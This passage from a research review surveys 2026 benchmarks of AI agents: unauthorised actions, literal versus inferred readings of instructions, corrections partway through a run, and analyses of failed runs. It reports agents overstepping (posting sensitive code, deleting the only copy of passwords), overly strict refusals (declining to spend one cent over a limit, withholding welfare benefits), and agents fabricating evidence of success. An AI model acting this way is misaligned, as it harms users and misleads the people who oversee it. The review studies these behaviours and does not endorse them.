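An agent that goes beyond the wording of an instruction can also do things the user hasn't authorised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often this happens. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and turned them into 286 tasks in a simulated environment. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and one or more actions the user has not authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and allows it to consult a forum. The agent finds the cause, but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

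Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort).

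In 19.1% of the completed runs, the agent also took an unauthorised action, so finishing the job did not show that it had stayed within bounds. A user who checked only whether the agent had found the programming error would be satisfied and might not learn about the forum post.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Asking may have prevented some unauthorised actions, but Zhang and colleagues did not assign agents to ask, so the difference could also come from the kinds of tasks in which agents chose to ask. The simulated user also always replied, whereas if the user is asleep during an overnight run, a question either stops the run or goes unanswered.

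The 19.2% figure is not an estimate for everyday work, because the tasks grew out of cases where agents had already misbehaved, and each one puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. A minority of the tasks include a malicious instruction planted in the environment, which has little to do with inferring intent. On the other hand, the judges looked only for the unauthorised actions listed for each task and would have missed any others. Each run was limited to five minutes, so the results may not apply to overnight runs.

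In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in commercial and open-source coding agents. They wrote 500 scenarios with harmless requests that an agent could complete without leaving its scope, and recorded about 7,500 runs. They then used fixed rules to check the files and logs for actions outside that scope. Across all combinations of product and model, agents overstepped in 10.8% of runs on average.

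The product made a bigger difference than the model. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source product that asks before it continues. As with Zhang and colleagues' result, this safeguard seems to need someone there to answer. The OpenHands figure also excludes runs that timed out.

The rates may be somewhat too high, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the rules had flagged were fine. All of these false alarms came from one type of scenario. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up, reports a rate of 19.5% over 10,000 runs. One would expect a higher rate there, because it searches for scenarios likely to provoke such behaviour.

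Describing the permitted scope in the prompt may reduce overstepping, though it is unclear by how much. Qu and colleagues tested Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, on 76 scenarios. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in whether the prompt included this description. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without it and in none with it. In the full benchmark, where the scenarios also varied in several other ways, the difference was 2.6 percentage points.

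One of these scenarios shows how hard it can be to tell an overeager agent from a literal one. The user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files. Qu and colleagues class this as overreach because the user never agreed to lose the passwords, but one could equally say that the agent took "tidy up" too literally. The task counts as complete because the junk files are gone, yet nobody can restore the passwords from what is left in the folder.

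Neither group ran a literal agent for comparison. Their results show that agents free to interpret a request often do things the user would not have allowed, but they do not show that a strictly literal agent would do less damage on the same tasks.

### Refusing to pay one cent more

Some literal errors are as harmless as the argument for literal agents suggests. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) asked people and language models whether they would buy flour for a friend's birthday cake at $10.01 if the friend had told them not to spend more than $10. Of the people who got this version, 92.3% said they would buy the flour, while the models almost always refused. One GPT-4o response recommended leaving the flour and telling the friend about the price.

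If an agent did this, the friend would find out straight away, would still have the $10, and could reply that a cent doesn't matter. The error is visible because the agent reports that it hasn't done the job, and easy to correct because the agent hasn't changed anything. Following instructions literally is fairly safe when the wording keeps the agent from acting. It is much less safe when the wording tells the agent to act, as it did for the agent that closed 9,800 accounts, which followed its instructions just as closely.

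Even a refusal does harm if nobody hears about it in time. If the friend doesn't read the message until after the party, the party goes without a cake. Other scenarios in the study have higher stakes. In one, a family earns one dollar too much to qualify for welfare benefits, and 79.1% of people would approve the benefits immediately. A model that refuses has again followed the rule and changed nothing, but the family goes without the money.

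The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and they answered single yes-or-no questions instead of carrying out tasks. Their strictness also depended partly on the prompt and the scenario. In *From Literal to Liberal*, Khan (2025) gave GPT-4o 20 similar dilemmas, and it chose the answer Khan considered sensible in 16 of them. That rose to 19 when a prompt told it to identify the purpose behind a rule before deciding.

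### Prohibitions that fade

A short trial reliably tests a literal agent only if the agent treats its instructions the same way throughout a long run. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that some models follow prohibitions less as a conversation gets longer but keep following instructions to do something.

Gamage gave twelve models a scripted task of investigating a software fault. Early in the conversation, each model read eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number, and five banned something, such as bullet points. Between 5 and 25 turns into the conversation, the model had to write a long report, which Gamage checked against the rules.

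Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time, so someone who checked only for that number would have thought the agent was following all its instructions.

The general claim in the title is stronger than the evidence. Gamage has results for individual rules from only four of the models, and one of those, Gemma 4 31B, hardly ever broke any rule. Most of the fading was in the rule about bullet points. Even at turn 25, Mistral almost never wrote "however" or used the first person, which the rules also prohibited. Qwen 3.5 often left out a required closing tag. The rules were also arbitrary, and Gamage did not test whether a model would stop following a prohibition that protects something important.

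The fading has two plausible explanations. The rules may lose influence as more text follows them, or a model that has used bullet points once may copy its own earlier reports. Models in Sinha and colleagues' adding task similarly became less accurate after seeing their own mistakes. Gamage favours the first explanation, but the experiment can't rule out the second.

A literal agent is harder to predict if it forgets prohibitions, though forgetting is not itself a literal misreading. Suppose the manager had added "leave wholesale customers alone" and tested the instruction on one batch of accounts. If the agent stopped following that prohibition later in the run, as Mistral did with the bullet-point rule, the test could go well and the agent could still start closing wholesale accounts in the thirtieth batch. Gamage suggests repeating prohibitions at regular intervals, which software could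 do without anyone watching.

### Which errors do people notice?

No published experiment seems to compare how easily people detect literal errors and wrong guesses about intent. This is a serious gap because the argument for literal agents depends on that comparison.

Mittal and colleagues described five types of agent failure to people and asked whether they had experienced each one, how serious it was and what they did about it. People can only report failures they noticed, so the survey can't show which types they tend to miss.

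In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people tried commercial agents. Many of those who watched OpenAI's Operator use a computer did not notice its errors as they happened. The agents also made wrong assumptions about what people wanted, but the finding about unnoticed errors does not separate these from other mistakes. People who miss errors while watching an agent work will probably miss at least as many in a report they read afterwards.

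People may also be slower to speak up when they do sense a problem. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites Corti and Gillespie (2016), who found that people are less likely to try to clear up a misunderstanding if they know they are talking to a machine. This finding well predates today's agents, and habits may have changed since.

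A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could write two final reports on the customer accounts, one from the literal agent that closed 9,800 accounts and one from an agent that guessed the manager meant nine months and closed 2,100. They would tell every participant what the manager wanted, show each one a single report, and count how many objected. They would also need a third report in which the literal agent closed about 2,100 accounts, because participants might otherwise be reacting only to the number of closures.

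## Experiments on correcting a misunderstanding partway through a run

In the experiments with literal and inferring agents, users corrected an agent only after it had delivered something. A correction in the middle of a run could save more work, because the agent may not have built much on its mistake yet. Researchers have tested this by leaving a detail out of an instruction and supplying it later. Their results suggest how quickly a correction becomes less useful. In an unattended run, nobody is watching to offer a correction, so the agent usually has to ask for one.

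### Taking a detail out of the instruction

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with tasks that agents could at least partly complete when given full instructions. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real code. A language model picked out details that an agent would need and deleted one or two from each task's instructions.

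These details are of four kinds. A goal is what the agent should produce, an input is where it should find a file or data, and context is background knowledge such as business jargon. A constraint is a rule or threshold for doing the work, such as "last 12 months". The manager who wrote "no orders this year" left out such a constraint.

Agents then attempted each altered task several times, and Pu and colleagues sorted the tasks by the results. A task is benign if the agent still succeeds and always ends in the same state. It is outcome-critical if every attempt fails. It is divergent if at least one attempt succeeds but the attempts end in different states. This last definition requires only that results vary, though Gulati and colleagues, who reused these tasks, plausibly describe the divergent ones as leading to valid but unintended output.

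Of the 285 tasks in the final set, 42% are outcome-critical, 33% divergent and 25% benign. These shares are weak evidence about ordinary instructions because Pu and colleagues chose them. Before that selection, 63% of the 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany were outcome-critical, 23% divergent and 6% benign, but even those candidates were made by deliberately deleting important details.

The other 8% of the candidates, 18 tasks, are the most relevant to literal misreadings. In these, every attempt failed in the same way, yet a language model judge found that the agents had followed the altered instruction. For example, deleting the age range from a request for all users between 18 and 34 leaves a request for all users, so an agent that lists everyone has fully followed the new instruction. Pu and colleagues call these cases "new tasks" and remove them because they wanted to study incomplete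 instructions. That suits their purpose, but their benchmark, and any experiment built on it, therefore leaves out the purest literal misreadings.

Agents also had a tool for asking a simulated user who knew the missing details. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts, averaged over the models tested.

| Benchmark | Full instruction | Detail missing | Detail missing, agent can ask |
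|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Letting agents ask the user questions recovered 56% of the lost success on MCP-Atlas, 33% on SWE-Bench Pro and 19% on TheAgentCompany. The conditions were favourable because the prompt warned agents that the task might be missing critical information, and the user was always available to answer.

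### Supplying the detail at set points

To test how much the timing of an answer matters, Gulati and colleagues switched off the question tool in 84 of the altered tasks, so the agent could not ask for the missing detail. Instead, it received the detail in a message 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the run, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." In two comparison conditions, the agent either had the full instruction from the start or never got the detail. They ran each task three times per condition with three or four models, for a total of 6,048 runs.

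The percentages are relative to the number of actions the same model needed with the full instruction. A case is one model working on one task, and the scores below are again the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing detail | Full instruction | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
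| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal at 10% of the run was almost as good as knowing it from the start. Learning it at 30% gave only a quarter of the benefit, and learning it at 70% gave none. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and all three models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When the correction came halfway through, two of them had built their work around JSON and had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

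The benefit of a correction fell more slowly with delay when the missing information was an input, and Gulati and colleagues conclude that this kind of correction remains useful until about the midpoint of a run. The MCP-Atlas results give that conclusion little support, because correcting at 30% or 50% of the run scored only 0.03 higher than not correcting at all, a difference of about one case in 28. SWE-Bench Pro provides stronger evidence, since a correction at the midpoint raised the score from 0.63 to 0.79.

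### Is a late correction worse than none?

Gulati and colleagues write in their abstract that an agent does worse if it delays any type of clarification past the midpoint than if it never asks. If this were true, someone who discovered a misreading late in a run would do better to say nothing until the end.

On SWE-Bench Pro, late corrections helped agents that were missing a constraint. Agents that learned of it 70% of the way through a run scored 0.74 and those that learned of it at 90% scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for those that never did. Late corrections also helped on this benchmark when the goal, inputs or context were missing. Across all three benchmarks, 12 of the 22 scores for corrections at 70% or 90% were higher than the matching score without a correction, four were equal and six were lower.

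Three of those six are lower by only 0.01. The clearest support for the claim comes from the missing input on MCP-Atlas, where a correction at 90% scored 0.25 against 0.33, a difference of roughly two cases in 28. The main text is worded more carefully than the abstract and describes the benefit as declining gradually, with no sharp cutoff.

Correcting an agent late can introduce new errors. In one office task, agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands. They rescaled the figures they had already written, and sometimes introduced rounding errors. The scores can't show how often this matters, because no agent fully completed any office task of the missing-constraint type, even when given the full instruction.

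Late corrections probably lose less value in code repair because an agent can rewrite its changes until it submits them, and the tests check only the final version. The commitment bound from the simple models assumes that nobody can undo committed actions, which is rarely true of a draft. On SWE-Bench Pro, a goal correction 90% of the way through the run kept about two thirds of its possible value, although a misunderstood goal should affect nearly everything the agent does.

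Like TiGanEval, these experiments score only the finished work, so an agent would lose no points for emails it sent by mistake before being corrected. The SWE-Bench Pro scores for late corrections therefore apply best to work that nobody else sees until it is finished. They apply less well to the agent that closed 9,800 accounts, because its actions took effect during the run.

### How far the timing results carry over

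Each row in the table above is based on only 18 to 31 cases, and the cases are not independent because several models attempted the same tasks. Some SWE-Bench Pro scores, including the 1.00, are higher when the agent gets the detail late than when it has the detail from the start. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to chance, and perhaps to a separate message being more noticeable than a phrase in a long prompt.

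The runs are also short. MCP-Atlas tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so a correction at 10% arrived at the first or second action. In a six-action run, the 10% and 30% corrections both arrived at the first action. The experiment therefore shows that a goal correction helps most in the first couple of actions of a short task, but it did not test whether a correction during the first hour of a ten-hour run would help as much.

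The four models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2) date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at changing course. Counting the best of three attempts also overstates how well the agents would do in an overnight run, which usually gets only one attempt. The researchers all work for PwC, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on using AI, though it's hard to see why this would favour one timing over another.

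*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports a similar difficulty on a separate benchmark of web tasks. When simulated users interrupt an agent to correct or revise their requests, even strong models have trouble adapting efficiently.

### When agents ask

If the user is away, an early correction depends on the agent asking an early question. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 further sessions on office tasks with the question tool switched on. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude. On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal had helped most when it happened much earlier than that.

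Gulati and colleagues call this natural asking, although the prompt included a warning that the task might be missing critical information and an instruction to use the tool to get it. Agents without such a hint might ask even less.

How often a model asks also depends heavily on the set-up. Pu and colleagues gave the same three models a near-identical warning on tasks from the same office benchmark, and got rates of 87%, 79% and 32%. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of incomplete instructions for managing servers and software, one model asked in 31.8% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in another. The first harness may have given it a more prominent way to ask.

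The most useful evidence on newer models comes from *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), which tests ten models on 156 short scenarios about emails, files, purchases and similar chores. In the first part, the model sees a proposed action and decides whether to go ahead, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In the second part, 48 of the scenarios become tasks for the model to carry out with simulated tools, and it can ask the user instead of acting.

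All ten models asked less often when they had to do the work.

| Model | Chose to ask when judging | Ended by asking when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

Describing a situation to an agent and asking what it would do could therefore give too reassuring an answer, especially with the two Gemini models. Pochampally does not establish what caused the drop. The acting version omits the proposed action and any mention of permission, and it uses a different response format. Any of these differences could explain the drop. A model that chooses its own action may also pick a milder one that needs no approval.

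The scenarios have at most three turns, and most are about permission. They show that recent models still ask less in practice than in theory, but they don't measure when an agent would ask in a long run.

### Gaps that the agent can't see

Models reliably ask for information when it is plainly missing. Pochampally included twelve scenarios that tested this, such as an instruction to move "the final report" when two files have that name. All ten models asked for the missing fact in all 600 trials. The models were only judging a proposed action, but the results show that they can respond correctly to missing information once they have noticed it.

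A literal misreading leaves no such gap. The agent with the customer accounts has a database, a clear action and a phrase, "this year", that translates directly into a date filter. It has no reason to ask which dates the manager meant, because as far as it can tell the manager has already said.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *AM-Bench*. They wrote one complete and six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks, and ran them with five recent models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. They scored task completion separately from compliance with the intended constraints, which here are rules about what the agent may do and which data it may access.

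| Version of the task | Finished the work | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents that weren't given a goal mostly got stuck or stopped to ask, and anyone returning to the run would see that the work wasn't done. When a constraint was missing, agents finished as often as with complete instructions, and every finished run broke that constraint.

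Huang and colleagues then estimated how much the agents' own questions could have raised success. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete task. This raised success by 24.1 percentage points when a goal was missing, but by only 3.2 when a constraint was missing. Since no run with a missing constraint had succeeded, the small gain implies that agents asked in only roughly 4% of those runs, even though an answer would have helped greatly.

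The design partly explains the zero, since an agent can hardly respect a ban it has never heard of, and a person might break it too. These hidden rules also differ from the manager's twelve months, which concerns the meaning of a phrase the agent did receive. The comparison still suggests that agents ask when they can't proceed, and that they won't ask about a misreading that lets them continue.

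A vague phrase can hide a missing detail better than an outright omission does. Pu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on one set of tasks with details either deleted or replaced by loose phrases such as "the file". It completed 29.6% of the tasks when details were deleted and 19.2% when they were replaced. They suggest that a loose phrase encourages the model to make a confident wrong guess, whereas a deletion may leave a visible gap. But a deletion can also leave a sentence that looks complete. In a spreadsheet task, removing the words "horizontally centered" produced an instruction to make sure all cell values "are in their cells". Every spreadsheet already meets that requirement, so an agent that read it literally would consider it done.

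The vaguest instructions may also produce fewer questions. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, the share of runs in which Claude Code, running a Haiku model, asked questions rose from 30.2% to 63.1% as the stated intent got vaguer, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level. The paper attributes the drop to the agent no longer having anything concrete to ask about. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists silently assuming a likely meaning as the most common failure when the agent has only one turn. In one example, the agent takes "clean up" to mean deleting every row with a missing value.

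Training can make agents better at noticing when they need to ask a question. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), models that passed 75% to 89% of tasks with full information passed only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Training a mid-sized model with rewards for well-chosen questions improved both its questions and its results. A model trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was needed in about 84% of all cases. Both methods train agents to spot missing information, and it's unclear how much this would help with an instruction that seems complete.

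### What a needless question costs

An agent that asks about everything can waste much of an unattended run, because nobody is there to answer. A needless question might take a minute in an attended session, but if an agent stops an hour into a ten-hour night to ask whether "this year" means the calendar year, and waits, it wastes nine hours.

Pu and colleagues tested how Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles this trade-off by varying what they told it about the user, with 300 runs in each condition. When told that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions, and the answers raised its average progress through the tasks by 25.6 percentage points. When told that the user was a busy executive to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The model dropped more than half of its questions but lost only about a third of the benefit, so it was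 fairly good at choosing which ones to drop. The dropped questions still had some value, though, and telling an agent that its user is asleep might also lead it to skip questions that would have helped.

One way to avoid the trade-off is to ask questions before the user leaves. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 software projects from real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. The agent can ask a simulated client any number of questions before writing the software alone. GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the tests on 6% of projects without asking questions, 49% after asking them, and 75% when given a complete list of requirements. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% with questions.

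These agents were explicitly told to clarify critical details. Early questions can cover only what someone has thought of by then. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements that were missing from the first request but came up later did so in the first quarter of the conversation. The other 31% came up after that, when an unattended agent's client might be gone. Even when the client had fully explained an initially hidden requirement, agents gave a wrong answer about it in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases, depending on the model.

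An agent that can't see its own misreading may do better to decide whether to ask based on what is at stake. Suppose that wrongly closing thousands of accounts is 200 times as bad for the manager as a wasted night. Stopping to ask is then worthwhile if the chance of a misreading is above 1 in 200. But an agent that has thought of only one meaning will put that chance at about zero and carry on, however high the stakes are. A rule that it must always ask before a large or irreversible action doesn't depend on the agent having doubts.

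It's uncertain whether agents do this of their own accord. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, agents asked more questions when the target was unclear, but not when an action could do more damage. Pochampally found that making an action irreversible reduced the share of trials in which models chose to go ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. But those models were judging a proposed action, and models are more cautious in that setting.

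Explicit rules worked much better. Pochampally gave three of the models short cases with a written policy on when to ask. Their accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was at least 97%. The manager could write a rule of this kind, such as a limit on how many accounts the agent may close without approval, without foreseeing any confusion about "this year".

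## Annotated records of failed runs: when errors begin and how far they spread

Records of failed runs show what happens when errors arise on their own and nobody steps in, whereas in the correction experiments researchers chose the error and when the agent learned of it. Several groups have read these records step by step, marking where each run went wrong and what followed. They found that errors usually begin early and often last until the run ends, but few of those errors are clearly literal misreadings.

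### Early errors and late signs

Zhao and colleagues studied runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. The runs were on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands into a terminal. Of the 1,794 complete runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each failed run, then two people read the whole run and decided every label themselves. They agreed closely on timing, with a kappa of at least 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and slightly less closely on causes (0.83). Both people started from the same draft, which probably raised their agreement.

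The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16, more than halfway through a typical run. The step 16 figure leaves out runs that never showed a sign, so it makes failures look somewhat more visible than they were.

The median fix window was one step. In 39% of failed runs there was no window, because the decisive error and lock-in happened on the same step. But 239 runs, about a fifth, stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. A person could perhaps have rescued many runs even after lock-in.

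Only 18% of agents gave up soon after a run had locked in. Another 24% spent most of their remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 steps, and 28% mostly ran checks that could no longer change the result. In 26% of failed runs, the agent at some point fabricated evidence of success, usually at or after lock-in. Someone who inspects the work can refute a fabricated report, but the agent that closed 9,800 accounts gave a true report, so inspecting the accounts would only have confirmed it.

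### A website in the wrong directory

Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which an early error spread without any sign. GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose changes the program Git tracks. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The move failed but printed nothing. Terminal commands often print nothing when they succeed, so the agent assumed it was in the right place.

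By step 6 the run had locked in. From step 7 to step 22 the agent wrote every page of the site in the wrong directory, and no error message appeared. At step 23 it tried to record the new files in Git, which returned an error saying the directory was not a repository. The fix window was four steps and the observability lag was seventeen. The agent had also run two Git commands at step 6, which could have revealed the mistake sooner. Git normally prints an error outside a repository, but it printed none at that step, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain why.

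The error affected every page but may not have damaged any of them. The agent could probably have moved the finished files into the repository in a step or two. Judged by the three claims for literal agents, this error was easy to correct, but it was not local and stayed invisible for most of the run.

The error was also about a fact the computer could check. Printing the name of the current directory at step 3 would have exposed it, and some command was eventually going to fail. The agent with the customer accounts would get no such failure, since every closure would succeed.

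### What counts as a first mistake

Rahman and colleagues cover more kinds of work. Of the 2,518 runs they analysed, 1,851 were terminal tasks (which they call computer use), 565 were software repairs and 102 were biological data analysis. They chose 1,423 of these runs for TRAVERSE, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a run.

A step counts as a mistake if the agent commits to a thought or action rather than just reading something, the step is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and it leads the task away from a solution. Two people looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement on which step this was had a kappa of 0.73, lower than the agreement on timing in Zhao and colleagues' study.

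Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if it solves the task despite its first mistake. Of the roughly 1,120 runs with at least one mistake, 69.5% never recovered. Mistakes also came in clusters, at the rates used in the two-state model. A language model classified 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as fresh errors rather than consequences of earlier ones, compared with 39% in the last third.

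The first mistake in a failed run is often of a different kind from the later ones. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. Someone who skims a record for error messages will therefore tend to find the later mistakes before the misunderstanding that caused them.

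Most failures were also silent, in that the last step looked correct by itself in 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs (the paper gives 83.5% elsewhere). Annotators labelled about 91% of all steps in these two areas correct, so failed runs don't seem to end on unusually convincing steps. Someone who reads only the last step learns little about whether the run went well.

### Where errors stayed contained

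The 69.5% figure is an average across kinds of work with very different results. After a first mistake, software agents still solved the task 72% of the time, while computer-use agents did so only 19% of the time. The average mostly reflects computer-use runs, which make up about three quarters of the runs with a first mistake.

Part of the gap could arise because the computer-use tasks were harder. Rahman and colleagues' counts allow a rough check. Software runs with no labelled mistake succeeded about 78% of the time, and those with a mistake did six points worse. Computer-use runs with no labelled mistake succeeded about 52% of the time, and those with a mistake did 33 points worse. Mistakes do seem to have been better contained in software repair.

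Rahman and colleagues credit feedback from the environment. When a software agent breaks something, a test fails or the program prints a traceback (a report of where it crashed). A passing test later confirms the repair. Terminal tasks often provide less of this feedback. The explanation is plausible, but nobody ran the same tasks without the tests, and Rahman and colleagues describe the differences between areas as directional.

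Agents that acknowledged their first mistake recovered about as often as those that didn't. The recovery rate was 76% for both groups in software, and 18% versus 16% in computer use. If feedback explains the difference between software and computer use, it may work by steering the agent's next action, whether or not the agent acknowledges the mistake.

Zhao and colleagues also found that in 71% of the 610 successful terminal runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered, usually within five steps. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But before recovery became impossible, the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. Responding probably helps, though these figures can't show how much, since a run in which the agent ignores its error is unlikely to count as a success.

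The 71% figure covers only runs that succeeded. Every failed run contained a decisive error, so when those runs are included, about 27% of all runs with an error succeeded. This is roughly similar to the 19% that Rahman and colleagues report for computer use, but the two studies are not independent, because both took many of their terminal runs from the same earlier collection, CodeTracer.

The two groups also counted errors very differently. Rahman and colleagues found a first mistake in only 23% of solved computer-use runs, while Zhao and colleagues found an error in 71% of successful runs. One study may count a small slip that the agent fixes straight away while the other does not. How often agents appear to recover therefore depends heavily on how serious an error must be to count.

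### Failures with no turning point

In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the annotators could not identify any one mistake as the first. The paper describes these failures as building up gradually. If that is right, the idea that one early error spreads through the rest of the run fits little more than half of the failures, and the 69.5% figure does not apply to the others.

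Some literal misreadings could be hidden in this group. An agent that reads an instruction literally may have no evidence against its reading, so annotators could label every step correct even though the run fails. Rahman and colleagues don't say how many of these 588 runs failed this way, and there may be very few.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested turning points without relying on anyone's judgement of the record. They restored the computer's exact state at various steps of failed software-repair runs and let the same agent continue from each step many times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success at that step. If the chance falls from 60% to 10% between two steps, the run mostly went wrong there.

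The study ran 15,576 continuations for 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. In 17 runs, one step accounted for at least half of the lost chance of success, while in the other 30 the loss was spread over several steps. This method does not depend on what annotators can see, and its results support the view that many failures have no sharp turning point.

The largest drop came early, often while the agent was still exploring the code. It came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The point of no return, after which the chance of success was almost certainly below 15%, came a median of six steps later, compared with a one-step window in Zhao and colleagues' data. The tasks and definitions differ, but lock-in labels may well make the window look too short, because a record of one run can't show what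 would have happened on a second try.

The results give less support to labels that mark a run's first mistake. Shen and colleagues had one person label runs by Rahman and colleagues' rules, then measured the agent's chance of success before and after ten of the labelled steps. At five of them, the chance did not drop. Ten steps and one annotator are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits the small difference between software runs with and without a mistake, since many labelled mistakes in software may do no harm.

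Shen and colleagues studied only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, because other tasks leave too little to measure. If an agent misread an instruction the same way every time, it would fail all eight attempts and the study would exclude the task. The evidence that errors begin early therefore comes from failures on tasks that the agent sometimes solved.

### Following an error through a run

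How long an error lasts doesn't show which parts of a system it affected. Wang, Wen and colleagues traced how errors spread in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question answering. The error stayed in one part of the system, such as a single agent's plan, in only ten runs, and it reached at least three parts in 43. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it in a message to another agent, which acted on it.

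Claude did all the labelling, and no human checked the labels. The median error began 18% of the way through the run, even earlier than in the other studies. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. The sample wouldn't include runs in which agents used such evidence successfully, so this doesn't mean that agents usually ignore it.

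Restoring the agent to an earlier state would often not have helped. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that going back to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. The same problem would arise with a literal misreading, since an agent restored to the start of its run would read the same sentence again.

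An error can affect many steps of a run while changing very little. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The error used up most of the run but made only two changes to shared systems, the renamed account and the misdirected message. Anyone checking the run afterward would see that the agent had copied no code, but could easily overlook the renamed account, which the agent never changed back.

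This run was an illustration from outside the sample of 95. In 92 of the sampled runs, the agents did nothing to any shared or outside system, so the sample can't show how often errors lead to lasting harm. Some of the runs that Rahman and colleagues analysed destroyed data, including a few that passed their tests.

### Misread instructions in HORIZON

Wang, Bai and colleagues compiled their catalogue, which includes the "churned users" case, for HORIZON, one of the few benchmarks with a category for misread instructions. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks of increasing length involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories, one of which covers ill-defined instructions and instructions that the agent only partly understood.

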